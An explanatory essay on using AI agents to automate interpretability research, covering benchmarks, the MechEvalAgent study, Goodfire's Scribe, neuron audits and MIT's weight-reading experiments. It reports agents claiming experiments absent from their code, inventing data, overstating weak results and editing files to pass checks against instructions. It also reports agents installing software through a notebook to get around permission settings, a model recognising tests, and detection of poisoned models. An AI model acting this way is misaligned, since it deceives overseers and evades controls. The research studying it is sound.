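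To find out whether Claude relied on its memory, the team corrupted the experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent sees the real result, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled numbers. Performance barely changed until α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply. The drop suggests that Claude did not rely on memory alone, since shuffled numbers should then have made little difference. Its steady performance at lower levels is harder to interpret, because it may have remembered the answer or still detected the pattern despite the noise.

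Even an agent that has not memorised a paper can often guess the answer. Claude, for instance, proposed a plausible mechanism for one of the other tasks from a single example. The judging may also be too easy. In the circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the paper gives only two roles, finding the start year (attention heads) and comparing the years (layers of neurons). A judge could match many explanations correctly just by noticing which kind of component they describe.

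Finally, comparing only conclusions ignores how the agent reached them. The agent wrote new sentences to test whether its explanations held more generally, while the one-shot version could not test anything. If both reach the same conclusion, they get the same score, even though a researcher has more reason to trust the agent's because it was tested.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing which circuits to test. Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object task out of their benchmark, and for their test on Llama-3-8B they used a circuit from a paper published after the language models' reported training cutoffs. Finding such circuits will get harder as new models are trained on more recent papers.

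### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The team swaps the weights that decide where the heads attend (KQ), then separately swaps the weights that decide what they copy (OV), and averages the effects:

distance = ½ (√JSD for KQ + √JSD for OV)

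JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after a swap. The team then checks whether heads that the agent has grouped together really are close to each other. A standard way to do this is the silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the head fits its group well, and a negative score means it is closer to another group.

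The experts' published groupings had average scores between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, which is better than random but usually worse than the experts'. The experts' scores were also low, which suggests that heads with the same label are often not interchangeable.

The test doesn't measure whether the description of a group is true, so an agent could group the three name movers correctly, describe their function wrongly, and still score well. Haklay and colleagues regard the test as a proof of concept.

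### Experiments that the agent only claimed to run

A written explanation can also misreport the experiments behind it. In a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued that the bottleneck had shifted from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents. One agent had reported ablation studies that did not appear in its code. A step meant to validate a circuit only checked whether a component's name was on a list. In *MechEvalAgent* (2025), Bai, Holtzman and Tan suggest that agents may have learned words such as "ablation" and "causality" without learning what the procedures require.

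Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent called MechEvalAgent to look for problems in interpretability research. It compares a project's plan, code and results with the final report. It also reruns the experiments without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings hold for other models or data. The group tried it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten on open questions, and people had produced the rest.

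More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility problem, and 80% had at least one coherence problem, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the results. In a replication of the indirect-object study, an agent reported strong support for its circuit, although the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the full model's. The team suspects that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another project, removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important. A third agent calculated its main result from the first 20 examples without mentioning this. People's projects had problems too, and one lacked code for two of the analyses in its paper.

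Human reviewers used the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the reviewers had not. The reviewers were three of the researchers themselves, and each project had only one reviewer. MechEvalAgent checked each project three times, and the team counted a problem if any attempt reported it. This gave it more chances to find problems and to raise false alarms, although the reviewers generally agreed with its assessments when they read them.

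Human reviewers in the study took an average of 2.2 hours to check a project, and often more than three hours if people had written it. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a person's. The full version, which could run the code, agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time. Versions that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time.

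MechEvalAgent also needs checking. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a passing mark, even though its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files and logged changes, but it still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Tan acknowledged that his group did not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent.

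## Reports from researchers who work with AI agents

Benchmarks test agents on questions with known answers, but researchers mostly want help with unanswered ones. Three reports from 2025 and 2026 describe how AI performed in research projects. The company Goodfire wrote about several months of using agents to run experiments. Nick Cammarata, who now works there, used AI tools to re-examine neurons of a kind he had once considered polysemantic. A group at MIT had a language model read and edit the weights of other networks directly.

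These reports cannot show how much faster the work has become, because none compares researchers who used AI with similar researchers who did not. The authors also chose which results to publish, as with the records of analysis by hand, so readers learn little about failed attempts. Some authors have a financial interest in good results. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* puts Goodfire's value in February 2026 at $1.25 billion, much of which presumably depends on investors believing that people can understand neural networks.

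### Goodfire's research agent

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, published in October 2025, describes an agent called Scribe that writes code, runs experiments and reports the results. In an early test, Goodfire gave it Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA), a sparse autoencoder for that model, and the E. coli genome. Goodfire asked Scribe to find interesting features related to known biology, and it found one that is active where the genome codes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2.

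This rediscovery suggests that Scribe can find real features, since people had reached the same answer independently. It is weaker evidence that Scribe could find something new. The language model behind Scribe may also have been trained on the Evo 2 paper, just as Claude could recall parts of the indirect-object circuit without using any tools.

The other examples required different amounts of judgement. In one, researchers briefly described a method for changing images, and Scribe carried it out. Scribe took the difference between an image generator's activations for smiling and frowning faces and added it while the model made new pictures. In another, Scribe searched for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. In a test run that Goodfire had not expected much from, Scribe found a direction in a vision model's weights that researchers could use to remove weights and reduce unwanted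 memorisation.

Agents also know about many subjects outside machine learning. For example, Evo 2 behaves differently when it reaches the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A specialist in neural networks might not recognise these, but an agent immediately recognises that they mark the end of a protein.

Goodfire's main practical advice is to let agents work in a notebook, a document that runs code in small pieces and keeps earlier results in memory. An agent that runs a complete script each time has to load the model again after every mistake. If loading takes five minutes, each experiment takes half a minute, and the agent needs 20 attempts, the work takes 110 minutes with scripts and 15 with a notebook. A notebook also keeps the code, results and comments together, which makes them easier for a person to check. But it can weaken security. When permission settings stopped agents from installing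 software, some installed it through the notebook.

Agents were much less reliable at judging their own results. An agent that writes software can run tests to see whether the program works, but an experiment has no such test. Goodfire found that agents tended to be too optimistic. They sometimes invented data when a bug or a blocked download kept them from the real data. They described weak results, such as an F1 score of 0.5, as meaningful, or emphasised the one input in 100 that supported their hypothesis. They also treated mistakes as breakthroughs, such as 100% accuracy caused by an obvious error.

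Goodfire had other language models act as critics to catch these problems. A critic could review a finished experiment, watch for shortcuts while the agent worked, or discuss the session with the researcher. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for an experiment. Goodfire also recommends giving several agents the same question and treating agreement between them as a form of replication. However, agents that use the same language model may all make the same mistake.

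People still had to review the results and could not keep up with the agents. Goodfire considers this backlog less harmful than one of unreviewed software, which can become too complicated for people to change. Researchers can leave an experiment unreviewed and carry on with related questions.

Goodfire gives no figures for how often Scribe succeeded, how many errors the critics missed, or how many hours the agents saved. It expected many of the failures to disappear as language models improved, but Bai and colleagues found similar problems in 2026, including conclusions that contradicted the results.

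### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main meaning, and that researchers missed this because their tools and descriptions were poor. His best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had seen its activating images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds looking for one thing they had in common and noticed a pointed V shape.

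This explanation also accounts for images outside the original two groups. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If the neuron simply detected animal faces and cars, it should have responded to the dobermann. V-shaped flames activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Researchers could test the explanation by drawing V shapes and gradually rounding them, as the InceptionV1 team did with curves. A complete explanation would also have to cover cat legs, which were on the original list of things that activate the neuron.

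The newsletter thezvi quotes the essay at length, including Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than 100 neurons that each detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. To his knowledge, nobody had noticed them, although he and his colleagues had studied the network for thousands of hours. More hours of the same analysis might not have helped, because researchers kept describing the neurons as lists of objects. When Cammarata gets stuck, he now asks how he would describe a neuron without using groups of nouns.

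He used a similar approach on language models. One neuron in a recent model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in Base64, which encodes data as text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" in both. Modern AI tools can do either step in seconds. A researcher without them could easily have decided that the neuron was polysemantic and stopped investigating.

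Some neurons still have several meanings after this kind of work. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually acquires new meanings related to the ones it already has. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which is related to "diy" but does not contain "iy".

Superposition, unlike recursive generalization, can put unrelated features in the same neuron. Cammarata lists it as one possible cause of polysemanticity but disputes how common it is in real networks. Examining a neuron at several points during training could help settle the question, since under recursive generalization related meanings should appear one after another.

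### What counts as one meaning

Cammarata gives estimates for two language models. News reports have compared both estimates with the result of the 2023 GPT-2 XL project he worked on at OpenAI.

| Model and year of study | What the researchers counted | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's explanation scores above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
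| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

A sample of 500 is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

or two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 66% to 74%, which is between 203,000 and 227,000 neurons in the whole model. If only 1.7% of neurons had one main meaning, a sample of 500 would contain about nine of them, not 350. Luck in choosing the sample cannot explain a difference of that size.

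This calculation accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling neurons and assumes every judgement about them was right. Suppose half of all neurons really have one meaning, and the judge recognises all of these but also sees a single meaning in 40% of the others. The measured share of neurons with one meaning would be 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70%, and a larger sample would not reveal the error.

The percentages for 2023 and 2026 also measure different things. In 2023, a neuron counted only if a simulator could use GPT-4's explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token. A neuron could fail this test and still have a single meaning. Cammarata describes one that responds to a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A person could easily recognise matching passages but might not know which word activates the neuron most. If the neuron activates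 only at the fifth token of a six-token passage, and the simulator predicts activation only at the sixth, the correlation for that passage is −0.2, which would make a correct explanation look useless.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since an explanation could score above 0.7 on the 2023 excerpts and still miss a second meaning at weaker activations. A fair comparison would apply the same test to both sets of explanations. Chen has done part of this by rescoring the 2023 explanations with a newer simulator, and their scores rose only slightly. The 2026 explanations would still need to be scored the same way.

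The estimate for Qwen3-32B is even harder to compare, because it counts each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. A neuron whose positive side responds to legal terms and whose negative side responds to sports would count as two poles with one job each, rather than one neuron with two jobs. Cammarata estimates that another 7% of poles have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. As thezvi points out, researchers have not raised the share of understandable neurons from 1.7% to 90% on the same measure.

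Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B audit preliminary. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, and promises more detail in a companion paper, which had not appeared when IBTimes UK and thezvi covered the essay. To evaluate the estimates, other researchers would need to know how often independent judges agree about a neuron and how well the explanations predict the neuron's response to new text.

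Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several neurons in its examples still look polysemantic to him. He finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

In the essay, Cammarata proposes treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network groups them for their similarity. That may explain well how such a neuron developed, but predicting when the "do it yourself" neuron will activate still requires knowing all three of its meanings, whether or not they are related.

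A loose definition also makes the claim hard to disprove. People who look long enough can find a connection between almost any two things, and they have found plausible meanings even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Researchers could measure this tendency by secretly mixing examples from unrelated neurons and asking judges to look for one meaning in each set. Cammarata's estimate would be convincing if judges found a single meaning in 70% of real neurons and 10% of the mixtures, but it would be little evidence about the network if they found one in 60% of the mixtures.

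Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The Hindustan Times article gives a deliberately strange example, in which a neuron for pointed objects contributes to a plan for world domination when a neuron for socks is also active. Labelling each neuron correctly would not reveal what the two do together.

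*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B. The search found thousands, including groups for grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The method may have missed groups on the other prompts. Where it succeeds, a researcher still has to work out how up to 128 neurons combine.

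Interpretability researchers were generally more reserved about the essay than other AI researchers. One OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. But an observer quoted by thezvi noticed that the most excited OpenAI staff worked on other subjects, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was only fine.

### Naming a game from a network's weights

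Most methods described so far require running the subject model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that an AI model could learn a lot about a network from its weights alone. They printed the weights of four small game-playing networks as text and gave them to GPT-6 Astra, a language model OpenAI had released in September. Astra correctly identified the games as Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout and Freeway. It had no tools and no list of games to choose from, according to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026).

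Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated this experiment at Britain's Alan Turing Institute for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so they had not simply guessed popular games. The ability is recent, as Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. The replication was informal. The team spent three days on it, had Astra and Opus 5.5 write most of the code, and did not get an independent review.

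The way the networks receive their input makes the games much easier to identify. Each network sees a ten-by-ten grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt explains which channel is which. In its simplest form, training changes a first-layer weight by

change in weight = −learning rate × error signal × input

If the player never enters a square, the input there is always zero and the weight keeps its small starting value. In Breakout, the player's paddle stays on the bottom row, so only that row's weights grow in the player's channel. A person can also easily spot the paddle's row on a heatmap of the first layer, like the one Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, made with a few lines of code.

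Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own to see whether Astra could recover more than the layout. They asked about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by standing still on it | The nine holes, in a three-by-three grid; the name of the game | How the player hits a mole |
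| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it | A moving target on the bottom row, with moving hazards on the way; the fact that "up" does nothing | The ship fires the hazards |
| A player who cannot leave the middle row fires up and down at targets | In one attempt, that "up" and "down" fire shots | In the other two attempts, that the targets are for shooting; in all three, that a missed shot can come back and hit the player |

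In the successful attempt at the last game, Astra noticed that the player never left the middle row although "up" and "down" had strong, specialised weights. It concluded with 64% confidence that they did something other than move the player. Astra rarely made real inferences like this about how a game works. Astra called the asteroid game Frogger every time, which fits the layout well but gets the source of the danger wrong.

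Naming a game also requires much less than understanding a whole network. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The game networks have about 17,000 weights, but Astra named their games easily.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested how much a model relies on what it already knows by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image-classification networks without naming the image collections or their categories. One network had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known collection with four categories of vehicles and six of animals. Opus named the collection and correctly found two groups of outputs. Ahmed then moved the vehicle categories to different outputs. Opus found the vehicle group in its new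 position but still interpreted the categories using the standard CIFAR-10 order, and it was wrong about every pair it interpreted.

Opus also described one network as trained on CIFAR-10's animal photographs, though the network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Ahmed ran most tests only once, and he tested a different language model than MIT did. But his results suggest that a correct name can come partly from structure in the weights and partly from a good guess about which collection a researcher would use.

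Prior knowledge probably helped Astra too. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who took no part in the MIT work, told Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had learned from earlier experiments by people. One of the MIT tests supports this. Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the attention heads that copy earlier text in a small language model, using a method from earlier interpretability research that nobody had mentioned to it. Nanda likewise described the work as "old school mechanistic interpretability research". An agent that applies known methods quickly could still save researchers a lot of time. But Barez thinks a comprehensive understanding of the most capable models is a long way off, and the networks in the MIT study were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

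Agents did much better with a network that Astra had designed. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra to write the weights of a Breakout-playing network in a single reply, without training it. Goworek and colleagues repeated this, then asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate the network into an ordinary program. Both could analyse the weights with code and read the game's source code, but could not run the network. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested.

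This is a rare case of a complete explanation with a recorded time, but the network was unusually easy to explain. About 96% of its weights were zero, which is unusual for a trained network, and Astra had planned what each active neuron would do. Astra also struggled to write a network for a task without a simple set of rules. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits classified 50% of them correctly, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

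### A small edit that improved a maths score

In the most widely reported MIT result, Astra changed 0.016% of the roughly 800 million weights in the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 difficult maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This time Astra could write code and run Qwen on practice problems a limited number of times. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours. This excludes any unsuccessful sessions and the time people spent preparing the task.

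Before the edit, Qwen usually repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced this habit to a direction in Qwen's activations to which the neurons in layers 15 and 19 contributed. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of its output weights, w, to the list of numbers that Qwen passes on to later layers. Astra took 64 neurons in each of the two layers and subtracted some of the looping direction, d, from their output weights:

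w′ = w − c × d

Here c sets how much to subtract. The edited neurons then push Qwen less strongly towards repeating itself. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

The Russian news article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* ("Like gene editing for neural networks") reports that after an edit to Qwen, the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. On 500 problems, finished answers rose from about 35 to 335 and correct answers from about 40 to 240. A few of the correct answers before the edit must have come from responses that hit the limit. Because the edit produced about 300 more finished answers but only 200 more correct ones, Qwen could have improved this much without getting any better at mathematics. Its score for following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, as one would expect if the edit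 had fixed a general fault.

The MIT group tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller language model that rarely got stuck in loops, and found no significant improvement. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that Astra could remove. Gemma is therefore a useful comparison, although the two models also differ in size and training.

Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that Qwen's gain shrank sharply with different sampling settings, which control how a model chooses each token. The MIT group used the same settings before and after the edit, so its comparison was fair. But someone who only wanted Qwen to finish its answers might be able to change the settings instead of the weights.

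Tests with more tasks suggest that the Qwen edit was an especially favourable case. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks. The best models could read small networks and write simple game or control programs as weights. They could not yet repair language models, and they often failed to tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

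*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares weight edits made by AI models with ordinary fine-tuning. The finished edits worked about as well as fine-tuning, but one model did worse when the comparison included its unfinished attempts. The paper concludes that such editing "adds legibility, not accuracy". That could still be useful for interpretability, because a researcher can look at the changed weights and see what the edit was meant to do.

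### Searching the weights for hidden flaws

The MIT group also suggested that AI models could find hidden problems in a network without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on pairs of small language models. They had poisoned one model in each pair by training it to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a secret keyword. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run any code.

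Astra picked the right model in all ten attempts when the poisoned examples had been part of training from the start, and in seven of ten when the team added them only at the end. Guessing would get at least seven right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of any ability.

Astra also misinterpreted its findings. In the first case, it noticed that the weights for a few rare tokens had been trained in one model but not in the other, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The tokens more likely came from the gibberish, which included tokens from the whole vocabulary. In the second case, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

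In a harder test, the team used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Two adapters gave the model a harmless personality, and two made it lie or run a scam. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 comparisons. Guessing would do at least that well only 1% of the time. But all 32 comparisons used the same four adapters, so Astra may have relied on a difference that had nothing to do with malice. It never worked out what the malicious adapters did.

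When the bad behaviour appeared only after a secret keyword, Astra did no better than chance, and in 64 attempts it never found the keyword or the behaviour. An auditor with ordinary tools could run the model, and the MIT group's results suggest that this helps. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too eager to agree with users), but it could when it was also able to inspect their attention patterns.

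## What limits the overall gain in speed

An agent that turns a network into a working program in six minutes does one task very quickly. Whether this makes a research project much shorter depends on how much other work the project needs.

The case for automation begins with the number of parts. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. If a person took ten minutes over each, labelling them all would take

307,200 × 10 minutes = 51,200 hours

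or about 26 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The ten minutes is an assumption, not a measurement. Olah gave many neurons in InceptionV1 less time than that, but his team spent months on the ten curve detectors. At one working week per neuron, GPT-2 XL would take more than 6,000 years.

A hundred people sharing the 26 years of labelling work would finish in about 13 weeks. They would then have 307,200 short labels but no account of how the neurons work together. Even if an explainer model produced the labels overnight, researchers would still lack that account.

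### A fast step in a slow project

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to estimate how much a whole program gains when one part of it gets faster. It applies equally well to research:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the total time that one step used to take, k is how many times faster that step has become, and S is how many times faster the whole project has become. Suppose labelling takes 60 hours of a 100-hour project and becomes 100 times faster. The project now takes 40.6 hours, so it is about 2.5 times faster. The table gives variations on this invented project.

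| Change | Labelling (hours) | Everything else (hours) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 10 times faster | 6 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Labelling 100 times faster | 0.6 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Labelling 100 times faster, everything else twice as fast | 0.6 | 20 | 4.9 |
| Labelling 100 times faster, but the labels need 20 more hours of checking | 0.6 | 60 | 1.7 |

Going from 10 to 100 times faster hardly helps, while doubling the speed of the other steps nearly doubles the gain.

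Faster labelling saves no time in projects that don't require anyone to label neurons. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes one such project. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, apparently because the model could tell that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, it seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so the researchers could use them again.

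Amdahl's law can also understate the benefit, because it compares two versions of the same project. When labels cost a few cents each, a researcher can search every neuron in a model for a topic, which few would have attempted by hand.

### Choosing questions and joining parts

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year they tried to improve scores for how well an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations, and he thinks they learned little. They made more progress once they asked what the autoencoders were useful for. They found that autoencoders help researchers find explanations they had not expected, but do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. Faster experiments in those first six months might only have produced more scores of doubtful value.

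His remedy is to start from a distant goal, such as stopping future models from recognising tests, and pick an objective task on today's models that stands in for it. He lets researchers follow their curiosity but aims to check after two weeks whether they can do anything new on such a task, which limits the time lost to a bad question. Agents could try several tasks at once, but someone still has to decide whether success on any of them would matter for the goal.

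Joining the parts into an account of behaviour is also slow, because researchers may have to follow a neuron's effects through later layers. Cammarata, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, compares neurons to control flow, the parts of a program that determine which instructions run next. He now thinks researchers should ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. If he is right, a label for what activates a neuron leaves out much of its purpose. The OpenAI team that studied weight-sparse models spent about a day on each of three unusually simple circuits, even after a program had found the parts.

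### Whether checking is the bottleneck

Tan argues that automation will not advance interpretability unless researchers can also automate some of the evaluation. His argument holds only if agents produce findings faster than people can check them, unchecked findings are worth little, and people cannot check much faster without automation.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Goodfire's researchers could not keep up with their agents, and the human reviewers in the MechEvalAgent study took 2.2 hours per project. At that pace, one reviewer finishes three or four projects a day, however many the agents produce.

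The second premise is too strong, because researchers can often check a sample. If a team checks 100 of 10,000 neuron labels at random and finds 80 correct, it can be fairly confident that between 72% and 88% of all the labels are correct. A sample of this size is enough to compare two labelling methods, and checking it takes a hundredth of the work of a full check. But the sample does not show which of the unchecked labels are wrong, so a researcher who wants to rely on one of them still has to check it.

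Tan himself gives a reason to doubt the third premise. He calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and many of the claims can be tested by intervening on the model. If an agent claims that an attention head supplies the name "Mary", a program can patch the head and measure the effect in seconds, while a biologist testing a claim about a gene might wait months for the equivalent result.

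How much this helps depends on the claim. A program can easily test whether patching a head lowers the probability of the right name. Showing that the head looks for whoever is not performing the action is harder, because someone has to design an experiment for which rival explanations predict different results. Agents often failed to do this in Khan and colleagues' benchmark. No finite set of experiments can show that the head does nothing else. Claims that a finding generalises are harder still to settle because, as Tan reports, even human reviewers disagree about what "generalises" means. One reviewer might ask whether the method works on other tasks, and another whether the insight holds for other models.

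Quick tests also help only if they are actually run. Agents have claimed to run ablations that were not in their code, so a team would need to specify the test in advance and run it outside the agent's control. A program could then do much of the checking without judging whether an explanation is good. The MechEvalAgent study provides some support for this, since its evaluator's judgments matched those of human reviewers much more often when it could run a project's code. Tan's bottleneck therefore seems to apply to designing tests and interpreting their results, but much less to running them.

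### Whether understanding compounds

The calculations so far assume that every neuron takes equally long to understand, but Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it goes on. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, in which each answer narrows the possibilities for the ones around it. He adds that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most.

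Understanding some neurons could make others easier to understand. For example, a researcher who already knows that the inputs to the car detector in InceptionV1 detect windows and wheels has few explanations left to consider. The total saving depends on how early the work gets easier. If every neuron in GPT-2 XL took ten minutes, the whole model would take 26 years. If the time per neuron fell steadily from ten minutes for the first to one minute for the last, it would take 14 years. If the time dropped to one minute after the first tenth of the neurons, it would take about five years.

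Wrong labels for some neurons could make other neurons harder to explain. Suppose a researcher uses the labels of three neighbouring neurons to explain a fourth. If each label has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three are right only 22% of the time, compared with 73% if each has a 90% chance. Labels may therefore need to be fairly reliable before explaining some neurons speeds up work on the rest.

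Another reason for caution is that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports. Maps that disagree are a poor basis for filling in the rest. Cammarata could reply that the choice of method affects which features a team finds, whereas everyone who studies a model's neurons starts with the same units. This is an advantage of studying neurons, although two teams could still label the same neuron differently.

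Researchers could test whether explaining some neurons makes others faster to explain. They would explain neurons in random order and record how long each one takes and how well its explanation predicts activations on new text. If understanding does compound, later neurons should take less time without a loss of accuracy. As a control, researchers could sometimes give the explainer labels from unrelated neurons instead of neighbouring ones. If those labels helped just as much, the speedup would not come from information about the neighbours.

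### Rare combinations

In the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda raised the worry that two neurons with harmless labels could do something dangerous together. Even an almost complete map would not remove that worry.

Ordinary text might never reveal such a combination. If two neurons are each active on one token in 10,000, independently of each other, both are active on one token in 100 million. The 4.7 million tokens behind a typical example page on Neuronpedia would have about a 5% chance of containing even one case. Testing every combination would take too long. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a program that tested 1,000 pairs a second would need 18 months. Testing every group of three at the same rate would take about 150,000 years.

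A complete map might make that search unnecessary. The weights show which neurons feed strongly into the same later neuron, so a researcher could ignore most pairs and work out what the others do together without first finding an example. But this requires explanations precise enough to predict small or rare effects.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, has a rough calculation of how precise they might need to be. The participants measure how much of a model's performance survives when an explanation replaces the model:

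share explained = (baseline error − explanation's error) / (baseline error − model's error)

Error here means the average error in predicting the next token, and the baseline uses little more than word frequencies. If the baseline's error is 7, the model's is 2 and the explanation's is 2.1, then the explanation accounts for 4.9 of the model's 5-point improvement over the baseline, or 98%. One participant estimates that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5, but warns that the numbers need checking. A 90% explanation might then cover grammar and common facts but miss whatever makes GPT-4 more capable, and possibly more dangerous.

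Another participant doubts that explanations need to reach 99%. A better model may differ from a worse one mainly in a few crucial places, and an explanation could cover those without a high overall score. Ablation may also cause some of the lost performance by disturbing the network. But this participant agrees that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would require something like 99.9%. The dialogue's best example of a component explained across ordinary text is the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, where one explanation reached 77% and a more specific one reached only 30–40%.

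Planting a hidden behaviour in a model could test whether a map of its neurons is good enough to reveal that behaviour. One team would train the model to misbehave only when two unrelated conditions occur together. A second team, not told this, would explain the model's neurons and try to predict the behaviour before seeing it. Repeated success would support Cammarata's hope that a full map reveals what matters, while repeated failure despite accurate labels would support Nanda's view. Even 300 successes in a row would only suggest a failure rate below about 1%, and naturally occurring behaviour might be harder to find than planted behaviour.

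Even if understanding compounds as Cammarata expects, it might still give no guarantee about rare combinations. Most of a network would then become quick to explain, but the rest would take most of the time. The curve detectors followed this pattern on a small scale, as they were quick to recognise but slow to confirm.

### Single-purpose tools and general agents

Teams also have to decide what to build. A single-purpose tool contains its developers' decisions about how to do one step. If general language models keep improving, they may soon make those decisions better, and the work on the tool would be wasted. Claude Code matched Khan and colleagues' purpose-built agent on their circuit tasks, but it often skipped the interventions. The agent's fixed procedure was still useful because it ensured that testing took place.

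Tools that give an agent new information seem likely to stay useful longer than tools that tell it how to reason. In the study of narrowly fine-tuned models, access to activation differences helped GPT-5 far more than extra prompts did. Even a better language model cannot deduce activations it has never seen, so it will still need some way to record and change them.

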